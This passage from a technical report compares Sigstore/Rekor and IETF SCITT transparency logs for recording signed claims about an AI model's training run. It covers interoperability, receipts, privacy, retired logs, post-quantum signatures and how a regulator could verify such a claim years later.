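15  CWT Claims
      1  issuer             https://lab.example
      2  subject            lab.example/models/tuned-1
      file-list digest      sha256:<digest of the file list>
```

If the payload is an in-toto statement, a verifier can rebuild the file list from the statement's names and digests and check it against the header. This works only if the names are the exact file paths, a requirement that in-toto leaves to the producer and consumer. Searching by digest would also require the service to index the custom field, so someone who has only the files may still need to get the statement from the lab or a model hub.

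## How far the two systems interoperate

lab.example can put the same in-toto statement in a COSE envelope or a DSSE one, and one certificate authority and one timestamp authority could serve both. Little else carries over. A DSSE signature is invalid in a COSE envelope, a proof from Rekor is not a SCITT receipt, and a client written for one log can't submit claims to the other. That was the position at the end of 2025, and the standards that the IETF finished in 2026 didn't bring the two systems closer.

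| Level | End of 2025 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Both envelopes can hold the same in-toto statement | None |
| Signature | Nobody can convert one kind to the other | None |
| Log entry | Rekor v1 has a COSE entry type, Rekor v2 doesn't | Sigstore kept v1 as its public default |
| Proof | The logs hash and sign different data | COSE receipts became a standard |
| Interface | Rekor has its own, SCITT's was a draft | SCITT's changed again and then won approval |
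| Log's public key | Sigstore distributes it centrally, SCITT's draft made lookup optional | SCITT's lookup became compulsory |

### One statement and two signing inputs

Suppose that the SCAI statement from the earlier examples is 1,200 bytes long, and that two certificates bring the COSE protected header to 1,000 bytes. The TEE's key would sign these two inputs:

```
DSSE                              COSE

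"DSSEv1 28 "                      84        array of four items
"application/vnd.in-toto+json"    6a        text, 10 bytes
" 1200 "                                    "Signature1"
the statement                     59 03e8   data, 1,000 bytes

protected header
                                  40        no external data
                                  59 04b0   data, 1,200 bytes

the statement

1,244 bytes in all                2,219 bytes in all
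```

The numbers in the COSE column are the bytes, written in hexadecimal, that CBOR uses to mark the type and length of each item. The last 1,200 bytes of the two inputs are identical, but the signing algorithm hashes its whole input first, so the two digests are unrelated.

The example uses ES256, a common elliptic-curve algorithm. Write e for the digest, d for the private key and k for a secret random number that the signer uses only once. The signature is a pair (r, s), in which r depends only on k, and

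s = (e + r·d) / k

with all arithmetic modulo a fixed prime. To convert the signature for the other envelope, whose digest is e′, somebody would have to compute

s′ = s + (e′ − e) / k

Converting the TEE's signature requires k, and anyone who has k can also compute the private key, because d = (s·k − e) / r. A tool that could convert the signature could therefore sign anything else with the TEE's key.

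### Certificates and timestamps

The signer's identity is more portable. A SCITT service could list Fulcio's root as a trust anchor, and the TEE could put its Fulcio certificate in the COSE protected header. The certificate lasts only minutes, so lab.example would have to register the statement before it expires, unless the service's policy accepted other proof of when the TEE signed.

Timestamps are also partly portable. NVIDIA's AICR tool gets its timestamps from an authority that follows RFC 3161, an older IETF standard. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), the draft of SCITT's HTTP interface, recommends a COSE header that can hold the same kind of timestamp, but it wants that header to be protected. The recommendation applies to statements whose truth depends on when they are made.

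Sigstore's timestamp covers the signature, so it proves that the lab had signed by that time. A timestamp in the protected header is made before the signature, so it proves only that the lab signed afterwards. To rule out a claim forged and backdated after a hardware flaw became known, a reader needs a timestamp like Sigstore's or a dated log entry.

### Rekor's COSE entries

Rekor v1 can log a COSE envelope directly. The client uploads the envelope with the signer's public key, and the log checks the signature. If the signer also signed external data, the client has to upload that too, and Rekor's *cose* (2024), the documentation for this entry type, warns that the log doesn't store it. This wouldn't affect lab.example's statement, which has no external data. The log entry would still fall short of a SCITT registration, because Rekor applies no registration policy and doesn't check that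 the issuer's name belongs to the key.

When Rekor v2 became generally available in October 2025, it had only two entry types: `hashedrekord`, for a digest with its signature, and `dsse`. Sigstore had removed nine others, including the COSE type, because few people used them and a smaller interface is simpler. It also removed the in-toto type, since an in-toto statement can be logged as a `dsse` entry.

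Rekor's maintainers examined how often people used each entry type when the public log held about 85 million entries. *Proposal to deprecate unused Rekor kinds in public instance* recommends closing the public v1 log to new entries of five types: alpine, rpm, rfc3161, jar and tuf. COSE is not on that list. One commenter strongly agreed with the proposal, saying that the differences between types caused many subtle bugs in client software.

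Sigstore later decided to keep v1 as the public default, so COSE entries still seem to be possible. It has also promised a year's notice before it closes v1 to new entries. But the Go package index marks the COSE package as missing from the latest version of its module. The developers may have removed the code or moved it, and the index doesn't show which version the public server runs. A lab that wants to use COSE entries should submit a test entry before its training run.

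### Logging a COSE file in Rekor v2

lab.example could still log its COSE file in v2 as an ordinary artifact. It would hash the complete file, sign the digest with its usual identity and submit both. Cosign has a command that does this for any file.

The entry would prove that somebody with lab.example's identity signed a file with that digest. Rekor never receives the file, so the COSE signature inside could be invalid, or the file might not be a signed statement at all. A reader has to get the file and check the inner signature, the headers and the hardware evidence.

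If the lab later adds a SCITT receipt to the unprotected header, the file's digest changes and no longer matches the Rekor entry. The lab would have to keep the original file or log the file again with the receipt in it.

A better method is to copy what Sigstore now does with DSSE. According to NVIDIA, recent versions of Cosign log a DSSE envelope in v2 as a `hashedrekord` entry, which contains a digest of the pre-authentication encoding (the left-hand input above) and the envelope's own signature. This method doesn't depend on DSSE, so the lab could submit the digest of the COSE input with the COSE signature, and Rekor could verify that signature with the TEE's public key. The lab would have to repackage the signature's two numbers, r and s, because COSE and Sigstore format them differently, but this doesn't require the private key.

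The maintainers similarly advised users of the discontinued types to do the parsing in the client and upload a `hashedrekord` entry. But a standard Sigstore client couldn't rebuild the COSE input, so somebody would have to write that step for people reading the entry.

| Entry | Signature the log checks | What the entry proves |
|---|---|---|
| Rekor v1, COSE type | The TEE's | The TEE's key signed this COSE message |
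| Rekor v2, whole file | The lab's, over the file's digest | The lab signed a file with this digest |
| Rekor v2, digest of the COSE input | The TEE's | The TEE's key signed an input with this digest |
| SCITT | The TEE's | The TEE's key signed the statement, and the service accepted it under its policy |

The third entry looks the same as one for a DSSE envelope or a plain file. Someone who monitors the log can see that the key signed something, but can't tell what kind of document it was.

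### Why a Rekor proof isn't a COSE receipt

Rekor and SCITT's standard log type build their Merkle trees in the same way, so it might seem that a proof from one could serve in the other. The trees have different contents, however. For entry 7 in the earlier log of eight, the first step would be

SCITT, standard tree: h7 = H(0x00 ‖ COSE statement)

Rekor: h7 = H(0x00 ‖ JSON log entry)

Microsoft's CCF: h7 = H(transaction hash ‖ H(internal evidence) ‖ data hash)

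Rekor's JSON entry contains the digest, the signature and the certificate or key, so a reader who applies Rekor's proof to the bytes of the COSE statement will get the wrong root.

The logs also sign their roots differently. Rekor signs a short text called a checkpoint. *sigstore-types 0.2.0*, a library for Sigstore's data formats in the Rust language, lists its contents: a string that identifies the log, the number of entries, the root and optional further lines. For the small example, the two signed inputs would be roughly these:

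```
Rekor checkpoint                  SCITT receipt

log2025-1.rekor.sigstore.dev      "Signature1"
8                                 receipt's protected header
root, written as text             no external data
                                  root, 32 bytes
```

Rekor's signature covers the size of the log, which the signature on a SCITT receipt leaves out. Rekor v1 can also return an "inclusion promise", a signature over the JSON entry, the log's identifier, the entry's position and the time. This promise gives a v1 proof a date, but SCITT software can't read its format.

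SCITT services can't always read one another's receipts either. Steele and colleagues warn implementers not to expect interoperability between different types of log. For example, *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a tree that omits the leading 0x00 and 0x01 bytes, so a program written for the standard tree computes a different root even when it has the right leaf.

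RFC 9942 also tells readers to accept a receipt only if the official registry lists its log type. The CCF profile's request for number 2 in that registry was still pending in the draft of 24 June 2026. Until the number is registered, a reader that follows RFC 9942 strictly should reject receipts from Microsoft's service.

### Two interfaces and two ways to find keys

SCRAPI, a draft by Birkholz and colleagues, specifies how a client communicates with a SCITT service over the web. lab.example would send its COSE statement to `/entries`. If the service can produce a receipt quickly, it returns one. Otherwise it returns an address that the client polls until the receipt is ready and can use later to get a fresh copy.

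| | SCITT, June 2026 draft | Rekor v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Client sends | COSE statement | Digest, signature and certificate or key |
| Log returns | Receipt, or an address to poll for one | Entry with its inclusion proof, after a few seconds |
| Getting a proof later | Service issues a fresh receipt | Client keeps the first proof or computes one from the log's data |
| Reading the whole log | Not covered | Standard read interface |
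| Finding the log's key | From the service's own web address | Through Sigstore's TUF repository |

The difference in the fourth row affects auditors. SCRAPI returns receipts but has no command for downloading every statement, so an auditor has to learn each service's own method. Rekor v2 publishes its entries as static files in a common layout, so one monitoring program could read any log that uses that layout.

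Rekor's interface isn't stable either. Its v1 and v2 encode keys, digests and proofs differently and return replies in different forms, according to k2gl's *rekor-client*, a library that supports both. A client for one version therefore needs separate code for the other.

After reading about Microsoft's Code Transparency Service, a member of Sigstore's community wrote in a GitHub issue that it sounded just like Sigstore, and asked whether anyone wanted to join the SCITT group to keep the projects' interfaces from diverging. Sigstore's developers presented their work to that group in January 2023, but the interfaces still developed separately.

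A reader needs the service's public key to check a receipt. SCRAPI has each service publish its keys at `/.well-known/scitt-keys` and recommends naming each key by its hash, so that a reader can confirm that the name and the key match. The list of keys is not itself signed, so the reader relies on the secure web connection and on knowing the right address.

Sigstore uses TUF (The Update Framework), a system for distributing signed files that expire and need regular renewal. Through TUF, a client receives one file with the keys to trust and another with the addresses to use for signing. Sigstore plans to start new v2 logs regularly and freeze the old ones, and TUF lets it do this without asking every user to change a setting.

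NVIDIA's engineers found that a client with an out-of-date saved list of addresses may treat the v2 log as expired and fall back to v1. Their tool logs a warning when this happens. If lab.example's TEE fetched the list at the start of a three-week training run, it might fall back to v1 at the end and hit its size limit. The TEE should fetch the list again just before signing.

A company that relies on both systems could put the SCITT service's key in its own TUF repository, since TUF can distribute any file. People who use the repository could then get both systems' keys the same way, though they would still need two programs to check the proofs.

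### The SCITT documents in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025 every SCITT document was still a draft, though the architecture was the furthest along. Roni Even reviewed it on 28 August 2025, a day before the final comment period closed, and found it ready apart from small corrections. Henk Birkholz and colleagues issued its last draft, version 22, on 10 October. Steele and colleagues issued the last draft of the receipt format on 2 December.

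| Document | Position in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Draft 22, 10 October | RFC 9943, June |
| COSE receipts | Draft 18, 2 December | RFC 9942, June |
| SCRAPI | Draft 06, 29 December | Approved, and waiting for an editor in August |
| CCF receipt profile | An individual proposal in June | Working-group draft 04, 24 June, submitted for approval |

SCRAPI changed a good deal during drafting. *SCITT Reference APIs*, the December version (Birkholz and Geater, 2025), still described key lookup as optional. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, invited final comments on draft 08 until 13 April (IESG, 2026). It asked for another revision on 21 May, according to the document's history (IETF, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, 2026).

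One of the changes would break a client written in the spring. In draft 10, from May, Birkholz and colleagues had the service answer a waiting client with a redirect, which could point back to the address the client had just requested. A program that follows redirects automatically could then keep requesting the same address. Draft 11, dated 26 June, replaced the redirects with "not ready yet" answers and made the receipt's address permanent. By mid-August the draft was in the queue for final editing, the last stage before publication. A lab that builds a client should use draft 11 or the published standard and check which version its service supports.

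The CCF profile started later. *COSE Receipts with CCF* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) was still a proposal by its four authors in June 2025. The IETF's *Review request* (2026) records that the SCITT group adopted it at the IETF's 124th meeting, in November 2025, and that an outside reviewer found it ready in April 2026. By July the SCITT group had asked for publication, but the steering group had not yet approved it. Microsoft's product therefore came before the standard for its receipts was final.

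### Signing twice

Signing the statement in both envelopes before the TEE shuts down, as an earlier section suggested, would take four steps:

1. The TEE writes the in-toto statement once and keeps the exact bytes.
2. It signs the DSSE input and the COSE input with the same key.
3. It sends one signature to Rekor and the COSE statement to a SCITT service.
4. It keeps running until both logs have accepted the claim.

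An attacker can't pass off a DSSE signature as a COSE_Sign1 signature, or the reverse, even if one key makes both. Every DSSE input starts with the letter D, and every COSE_Sign1 input starts with the byte 0x84, so no input can belong to both. Cryptographers usually advise against using one key for two purposes because it might allow this attack.

The last step guards against a rejection by either log, because the software can still correct the mistake and sign again.

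By the earlier size estimates, the evidence from one server would take up at most about 347 KB in the two formats combined. The lab also has to publish every later correction in both systems, which is a bigger burden than the storage. If it publishes a correction in only one, readers of the two systems will have different accounts of the same model.

Existing software can produce both signatures. NVIDIA's release process already uses Cosign to sign in-toto statements in DSSE, and a general COSE library can produce the COSE signature. The lab would have to write the code that runs them together inside the TEE. Signing in both formats is the best of the three bridges for a new training run, because a reader needs software for only one of them.

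### Wrapping a Sigstore bundle in COSE

If the TEE signed only a DSSE envelope, the lab can still wrap it in a COSE envelope signed with its company key. The lab should wrap the whole Sigstore bundle so that a SCITT service could check the inner signature without contacting Sigstore. The service's operator could then write a policy that rejects bundles with invalid signatures. SCRAPI requires the service to identify the payload's type from the signed message rather than from HTTP headers, which are unsigned and which an auditor can't replay later.

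The operator would need a Sigstore verifier and a current copy of Sigstore's trusted keys. It would also have to keep each old copy, because an auditor who repeats the check in three years will need the same set of keys.

Changes in Sigstore's own formats can also prevent interoperation. NVIDIA reports that versions of Cosign before 3.1.0 log DSSE envelopes in Rekor v2 with an older entry type, which no released version of sigstore-go, Sigstore's library for Go, can verify. A SCITT service that used that library would refuse bundles with these entries even though nobody had tampered with them. The lab can't repair such a bundle by editing it because the log entry is permanent.

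Readers must also check both layers. The lab signs the outer layer with its company key, which will not match the hardware quote, so readers must compare the quote with the key used for the inner signature.

### One log with two kinds of proof

The third bridge would move the work to the log's operator, so lab.example would submit its claim once and get back both a COSE receipt and a Rekor-style proof.

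The operator of a SCITT service that uses the standard tree could also publish a checkpoint for each root. This takes only one extra signature per root, and witnesses that support checkpoints could then co-sign the log. But Sigstore clients would still reject the proof, because the entry at the bottom of the tree would be a COSE statement instead of the JSON entry they require.

Making Rekor work with SCITT would take more than issuing new receipts. Its operators could sign their roots in COSE form and issue receipts for the JSON entries, since RFC 9942 covers any kind of document. But a SCITT reader starts with a COSE statement, so somebody would have to define a new log type with rules for rebuilding the JSON entry from the statement's digest, signature and certificate, and add it to the registry. Even then, Rekor would not be a SCITT service until it recorded a registration policy and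 accepted COSE statements.

The operator could avoid these problems by running two trees and adding each claim to both. The lab would then submit each claim only once, but it would still have to sign the claim twice for existing clients to be able to check the proofs.

Only the log's operator can build this bridge, because both kinds of proof must be signed with the log's key. The bridge also protects readers less than two separate logs would. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of each tree and issue matching proofs from each version, so a reader who demanded both proofs would still be trusting one party.

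## Who can verify the claims, what the logs reveal and how long proofs last

Sigstore is easier for outsiders to use today, because anyone can add a claim to its public log and check one with released software. SCITT gives a lab more ways to keep a claim confidential, and a SCITT service can issue new proofs for old claims. But whether a regulator can still check lab.example's checkpoint after five years depends mostly on which files somebody saved when the claim was made.

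### Software and services in 2026

An outsider needs very little to check an ordinary Sigstore signature. In a May 2025 example from Sigstore, a user downloads a Java library and its bundle, then runs one Cosign command that names the GitHub project expected to have signed it. Sigstore runs the same conformance tests on its clients and publishes the results. Outside AI, three software distributors (Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central) adopted Sigstore-signed in-toto statements between May 2024 and January 2025, according to the project's blog, Sigstore (2026).

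SCITT has several working services but no obvious place for an outside lab to register a claim. Anyone can read Microsoft's ledger, but it covers only Microsoft's own services. Minutes from a November 2025 session (IETF, 2025) list two deployed implementations of COSE receipts, Microsoft's and Forestrie from DataTrails. In that session's chat log (IETF, 2025), Orie Steele links to a third service, built at Tradeverifyd. By July 2026, Action State Group, which develops signed records of what AI agents do, was running a live log with the standard SCITT tree. None of these appears to match Rekor's open access and range of clients.

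The services can work together, though. Slides from the SCITT group's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, published by the IETF (2026), describe a test in which one statement signed by Microsoft went to two independent services, a CCF node and Action State Group's log. Both receipts verified even though the two logs build their trees differently, and the testers used separately written programs in Python and Go. The test didn't cover the hash envelope because the statement contained its full payload. Action State Group also published 32 test cases for other developers, but these don't have the standing of Sigstore's official suite.

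Some of the problems at that event would affect lab.example too. Each of the seven teams had its own rule for turning a payload into bytes and then into an identifier. One team learned from its own mistake that hashing the bytes of an identifier gives a different result from hashing the hexadecimal text that represents them. A lab that derives its SCITT subject from a file list could easily make the same mistake. Five of the printed examples in RFC 9943 also contain syntax errors, so a developer who copies them into a parser will get an error.

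At the same meeting, Evangelos Haleplidis presented a plan from CoEvolution, an EU-funded project, to register an "AI model bill of materials" with SCITT. The bill of materials is a set of linked documents about a model's datasets, risks and assessments, and each document would be a separate statement. The plan doesn't mention hardware evidence, but it is the closest any SCITT project comes to a claim about training.

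It isn't clear whether the SCITT group will standardise such uses. Its chairs said the main work was complete and offered the options of winding down, taking on a new charter, or keeping an informal registry of payload formats. The group's mailing list, archived by the IETF (2026), was still busy in the autumn. In late September the group reopened one section of the CCF receipt profile for comment and asked whether to adopt a profile for another type of log.

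### What a log reveals about a training run

A training claim can reveal which data a lab used, how large its cluster is and when it finished a model. Rekor v2 exposes little of this directly, because an entry contains only a digest, a signature and a certificate or key. But a Fulcio certificate identifies the signer, and Fulcio has its own public log of certificates, so a lab that uses the public Fulcio reveals its signing identity even if it sends nothing to Rekor. Since August 2025, anyone has been able to search a copy of Rekor's public log in BigQuery, Google's database service.

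If lab.example's TEE signs at the end of the run, a competitor who watches the log for the lab's name learns roughly when training ended, perhaps months before release. The lab could avoid this by signing with a self-managed key, because the log entry would then contain no name. The competitor could connect the key to the lab only after the lab published its statement.

The statement itself reveals more. A digest hides a text only from people who can't guess it. If lab.example trained on an unmodified public dataset, a competitor could build the same manifest, hash it and find a match. Adding a long random value to the manifest before hashing would prevent this, but outsiders would then need that value to check the digest. The hardware evidence is also revealing, because a claim with quotes from 1,024 servers shows the cluster's approximate size. Publishing a short attestation result instead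 of the quotes would hide most of this.

A SCITT transparency service may see everything issuers submit. Birkholz and colleagues state that issuers trust the service to keep submitted statements confidential, and must check beforehand that its privacy practices suit the content. A service can reduce the risk of disclosure by keeping only hashes in its log, but someone who compares the log with related databases might still work out the order in which a lab built, signed and uploaded its artifacts.

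Encrypting the payload doesn't hide the envelope's header. The subject `lab.example/models/tuned-1` would reveal the name of an unreleased model, so the lab should use a random identifier until release. A hash envelope's optional header value for the original file's location can also leak information.

| Choice | What others can still see | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Log only a digest | Signer or key, time of logging, digest | The content, unless the lab supplies it |
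| Encrypt the SCITT payload | Issuer, subject, approximate size | The content, until the lab releases the key |
| Run a private log | Nothing, except what the lab shares | The ability to search for undisclosed claims or compare versions of the log |

The choice between logging only a digest and logging an encrypted statement matters if the lab stops cooperating. If the lab logged only a digest and then deleted the original, nobody can recover the claim. A SCITT log that keeps complete statements would still hold the encrypted one, and a regulator could demand the key or hold a copy of it from the start. But the encrypted statement can't be removed from a public log later, and Sigstore (2025) notes that some attackers already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later.

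Either system can use a private log. Sigstore's verification library accepts a custom file of trusted keys, according to Sigstore, so the lab can run its own services and give that file to its customers.

lab.example could avoid most of these losses by splitting its claim in two. A public statement would contain the checkpoint's digest, the attestation result and the digest of a second, confidential statement, which would list the datasets and include a random value. The TEE would sign both. To hide when training ended, the lab could register the public statement with a regulator's private SCITT service at once and with a public service on release. The regulator would get an early date and the public would get a later one.

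### Expired certificates and retired logs

Every certificate from the training run will have expired long before the regulator checks it. Fulcio's certificates last only ten minutes, according to Sigstore, but the timestamp in the bundle lets a reader check that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. A reader can't check this with an undated SCITT receipt, so lab.example should choose a service that dates its receipts.

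If the TEE signs for Sigstore with its own key and no certificate, the reader has to set the key's validity period. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-54787* describes a flaw in sigstore-go that made the library ignore this period. Anyone who obtained an expired key could have signed a new bundle that the library would accept.

Logs also shut down. Sigstore tells users to store the inclusion proof with the artifact. A reader who has the log's old public key can still check that proof after the log is gone, as with a SCITT receipt.

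Certificate Transparency shows how quickly a log can disappear. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt would make its older logs read-only on 30 November 2025 and shut them down three months later. Google had kept mirrors of some retired logs, but Boneff (2026) announced in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* that these would close too and directed readers to copies at the Internet Archive.

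A stored receipt can prove only its own claim. An auditor needs the log's full contents to search for other claims by the same lab or to check whether the operator kept two versions of the log. The log type that the SCITT group considered in September makes it easy to delete old data, which its supporters list as an advantage. The operator of a log of training claims should keep its entries, or give them to an archive, for as long as people use the models.

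File formats can also change while the signature stays valid. *CPython Sigstore bundles migrated to include checkpoints* reports that newer Sigstore tools flagged the bundles for past Python releases because they lacked a checkpoint, a value from the log that the format had come to require. Two engineers repaired the bundles with a script and didn't have to sign anything again. Such a repair would be harder after the log had closed, because the checkpoint comes from there.

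### A ledger that restarts under a new identity

If Microsoft's ledger loses too many of its machines at once, CCF can start a successor that continues the old record under a new service identity. Microsoft warns that a dishonest operator could start the successor from an earlier point, dropping the latest entries.

Suppose the old ledger had 1,000 entries and lab.example's claim was number 950. If the successor starts from only the first 900, the claim is no longer in the ledger, but its receipt still verifies with the old key, so a reader who checks only the receipt won't notice. Microsoft therefore advises that whenever the service's identity changes, clients check that the successor still includes the entries for which they hold receipts. Clients should also look for a record of the change in the ledger. If the claim is missing, the old receipt is good evidence that somebody removed it.

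Rekor v2 avoids this problem during planned changes because each new log starts empty and the old one stays frozen.

### Quantum computers and old signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from an elliptic-curve public key. Nobody has built one yet, but Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* reports that Google has set 2029 as the date for moving to algorithms that should resist such machines. Until then, the fine-tuning claim depends on elliptic-curve signatures from the TEE, the lab's certificate authority, the log and Intel. An attacker who could forge all of them could invent a training run and date it to any year.

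Hash functions are much less exposed than signatures. Transparency.dev estimates that a 256-bit hash would still have the equivalent of 128 bits of security. In both systems, the regulator can therefore save the log's root in 2027 and later recompute the hashes from the claim to that root, without relying on any signature. A match proves that the claim existed in 2027, before anyone could forge the signatures in it. The saved root must come from the regulator's own records, because an attacker could later forge a signed root too.

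New claims need quantum-resistant signatures. The main candidate is ML-DSA, a US standard with much larger keys and signatures. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) gives 3,309 bytes for a signature at the middle security level, compared with about 70 for an elliptic-curve signature, and 1,952 bytes for a public key. One key and one signature together would still be only about 5% of the largest estimate for the size of one server's hardware evidence. The larger key also works with the 64-byte field in the TDX quote, because that field holds a hash of the key.

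Conner compares three ways to change Sigstore:

| Design | Size of a bundle | What gains protection | Works with existing clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Sigstore | 6.5 KB | Nothing | Yes |
| Second signature on log data | 16.9 KB | The log | Yes |
| Second signature in each certificate, plus the log change | 43.6 KB | The certificate and the log | Yes |
| One signature for a batch of certificates, plus the log change | 15.1 KB | The certificate and the log | No |

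Existing clients would ignore the additional signatures, so users would gain no protection until they updated their clients. None of the three designs changes the signature on the artifact itself, so lab.example's TEE would also have to generate an ML-DSA key. Otherwise, an attacker could still forge its training claim.

In *Simplicity through Transparency*, Sigstore maintainer Hayden Blauzvern proposes a larger redesign that would reduce the verification data to a signed checkpoint and change the format of log entries, partly to protect users' privacy. This might solve the size problem and hide some of what Rekor now reveals, but it is consistent with Sigstore's warning that the move will break clients.

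Sigstore has already done some of the groundwork for changing algorithms. Most of its software used to have a single algorithm built in. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a new registry of permitted combinations of signature algorithm and hash. The operator of a private log can choose which of these combinations it accepts. In one demonstration, a private Rekor log rejected a signature of the usual kind because its operator had allowed only two others.

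COSE has an advantage here because its messages already include a field for the algorithm. Musings on Digital Identity's *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026) announced the publication of RFC 9964, which defines how to use ML-DSA in COSE. A SCITT statement can therefore switch to ML-DSA without a new envelope. But the issuer, the service and every reader need software that supports it, and each service must decide when to stop accepting the old algorithms.

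The algorithm field can also be dangerous. Trail of Bits points to JSON Web Tokens, where some libraries accepted tokens with the algorithm set to "none", so anyone could forge one. COSE's signature covers the algorithm field, but software has to read that field before it can check the signature. Software that verifies SCITT statements should therefore get the permitted algorithm for each key from its own settings and reject any message that specifies a different one.

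Birkholz and colleagues allow a SCITT service to use a different key and algorithm for each receipt, which would help with old claims. In 2029 the service could issue an ML-DSA receipt for a claim from 2027, and the regulator could rely on that receipt after the old signatures became forgeable. The operator of a frozen Rekor log could re-sign its last root with ML-DSA, but somebody would have to update all the old bundles.

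A SCITT proposal from July 2026 might help during the changeover. It would let several parties sign the same statement, each with its own algorithm, and require the service to check every signature. The TEE could then sign once with each algorithm.

### A regulator checks the checkpoint in 2032

Suppose lab.example's fine-tuning run ended in March 2027, the TEE signed the claim in both envelopes, and a regulator examines the model in March 2032. It would need:

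- the checkpoint, the signed statements, the Sigstore bundle and the SCITT receipt
- the TDX quote and GPU reports, with the manufacturers' certificates and the approved measurements from 2027
- the public keys of both logs and of the authorities that issued the certificates and timestamps
- a root from each log that the regulator saved in 2027, with a proof that leads from the claim to that root
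- any confidential statement, with its random value or decryption key
- software that can still read the 2027 formats

The regulator should collect these files in 2027. By 2032 the lab may have closed, or may prefer not to find them.

| What has happened by 2032 | Sigstore copy | SCITT copy |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates have expired | The bundle's timestamp shows that the certificate was valid | The regulator needs a dated receipt |
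| The log has closed | The bundle verifies with the saved keys | The receipt verifies with the saved key |
| The log has restarted | The old log's key still applies | The regulator checks that the successor includes the claim |
| Elliptic-curve signatures are forgeable | The regulator needs its saved root | The regulator needs its saved root or a newer ML-DSA receipt |

The hardware evidence is harder to judge. At the Vienna meeting, Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute discussed a valid log record accompanied by hardware evidence that lacks a fresh nonce. According to IETF slides, Sokolov recommends accepting the record, rejecting the claim about the hardware and reporting the reason. A regulator who applied this rule in 2032 would reject every training claim from 2027, because no training machine would be left to answer a new nonce. The regulator should instead look for a logged attestation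 result from a verifier that sent a nonce during the run.

The regulator will need more than a single "valid" or "invalid" to record its findings. *SCITT Composite Verification* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, describes a report that lists which statements passed, which evidence is missing or stale, and which statements conflict. For lab.example, such a report might show that the checkpoint matches, that the lab logged its claim in March 2027, and that Intel has since found a flaw in the firmware. The regulator would then have to decide whether anyone could have exploited the flaw in 2027.
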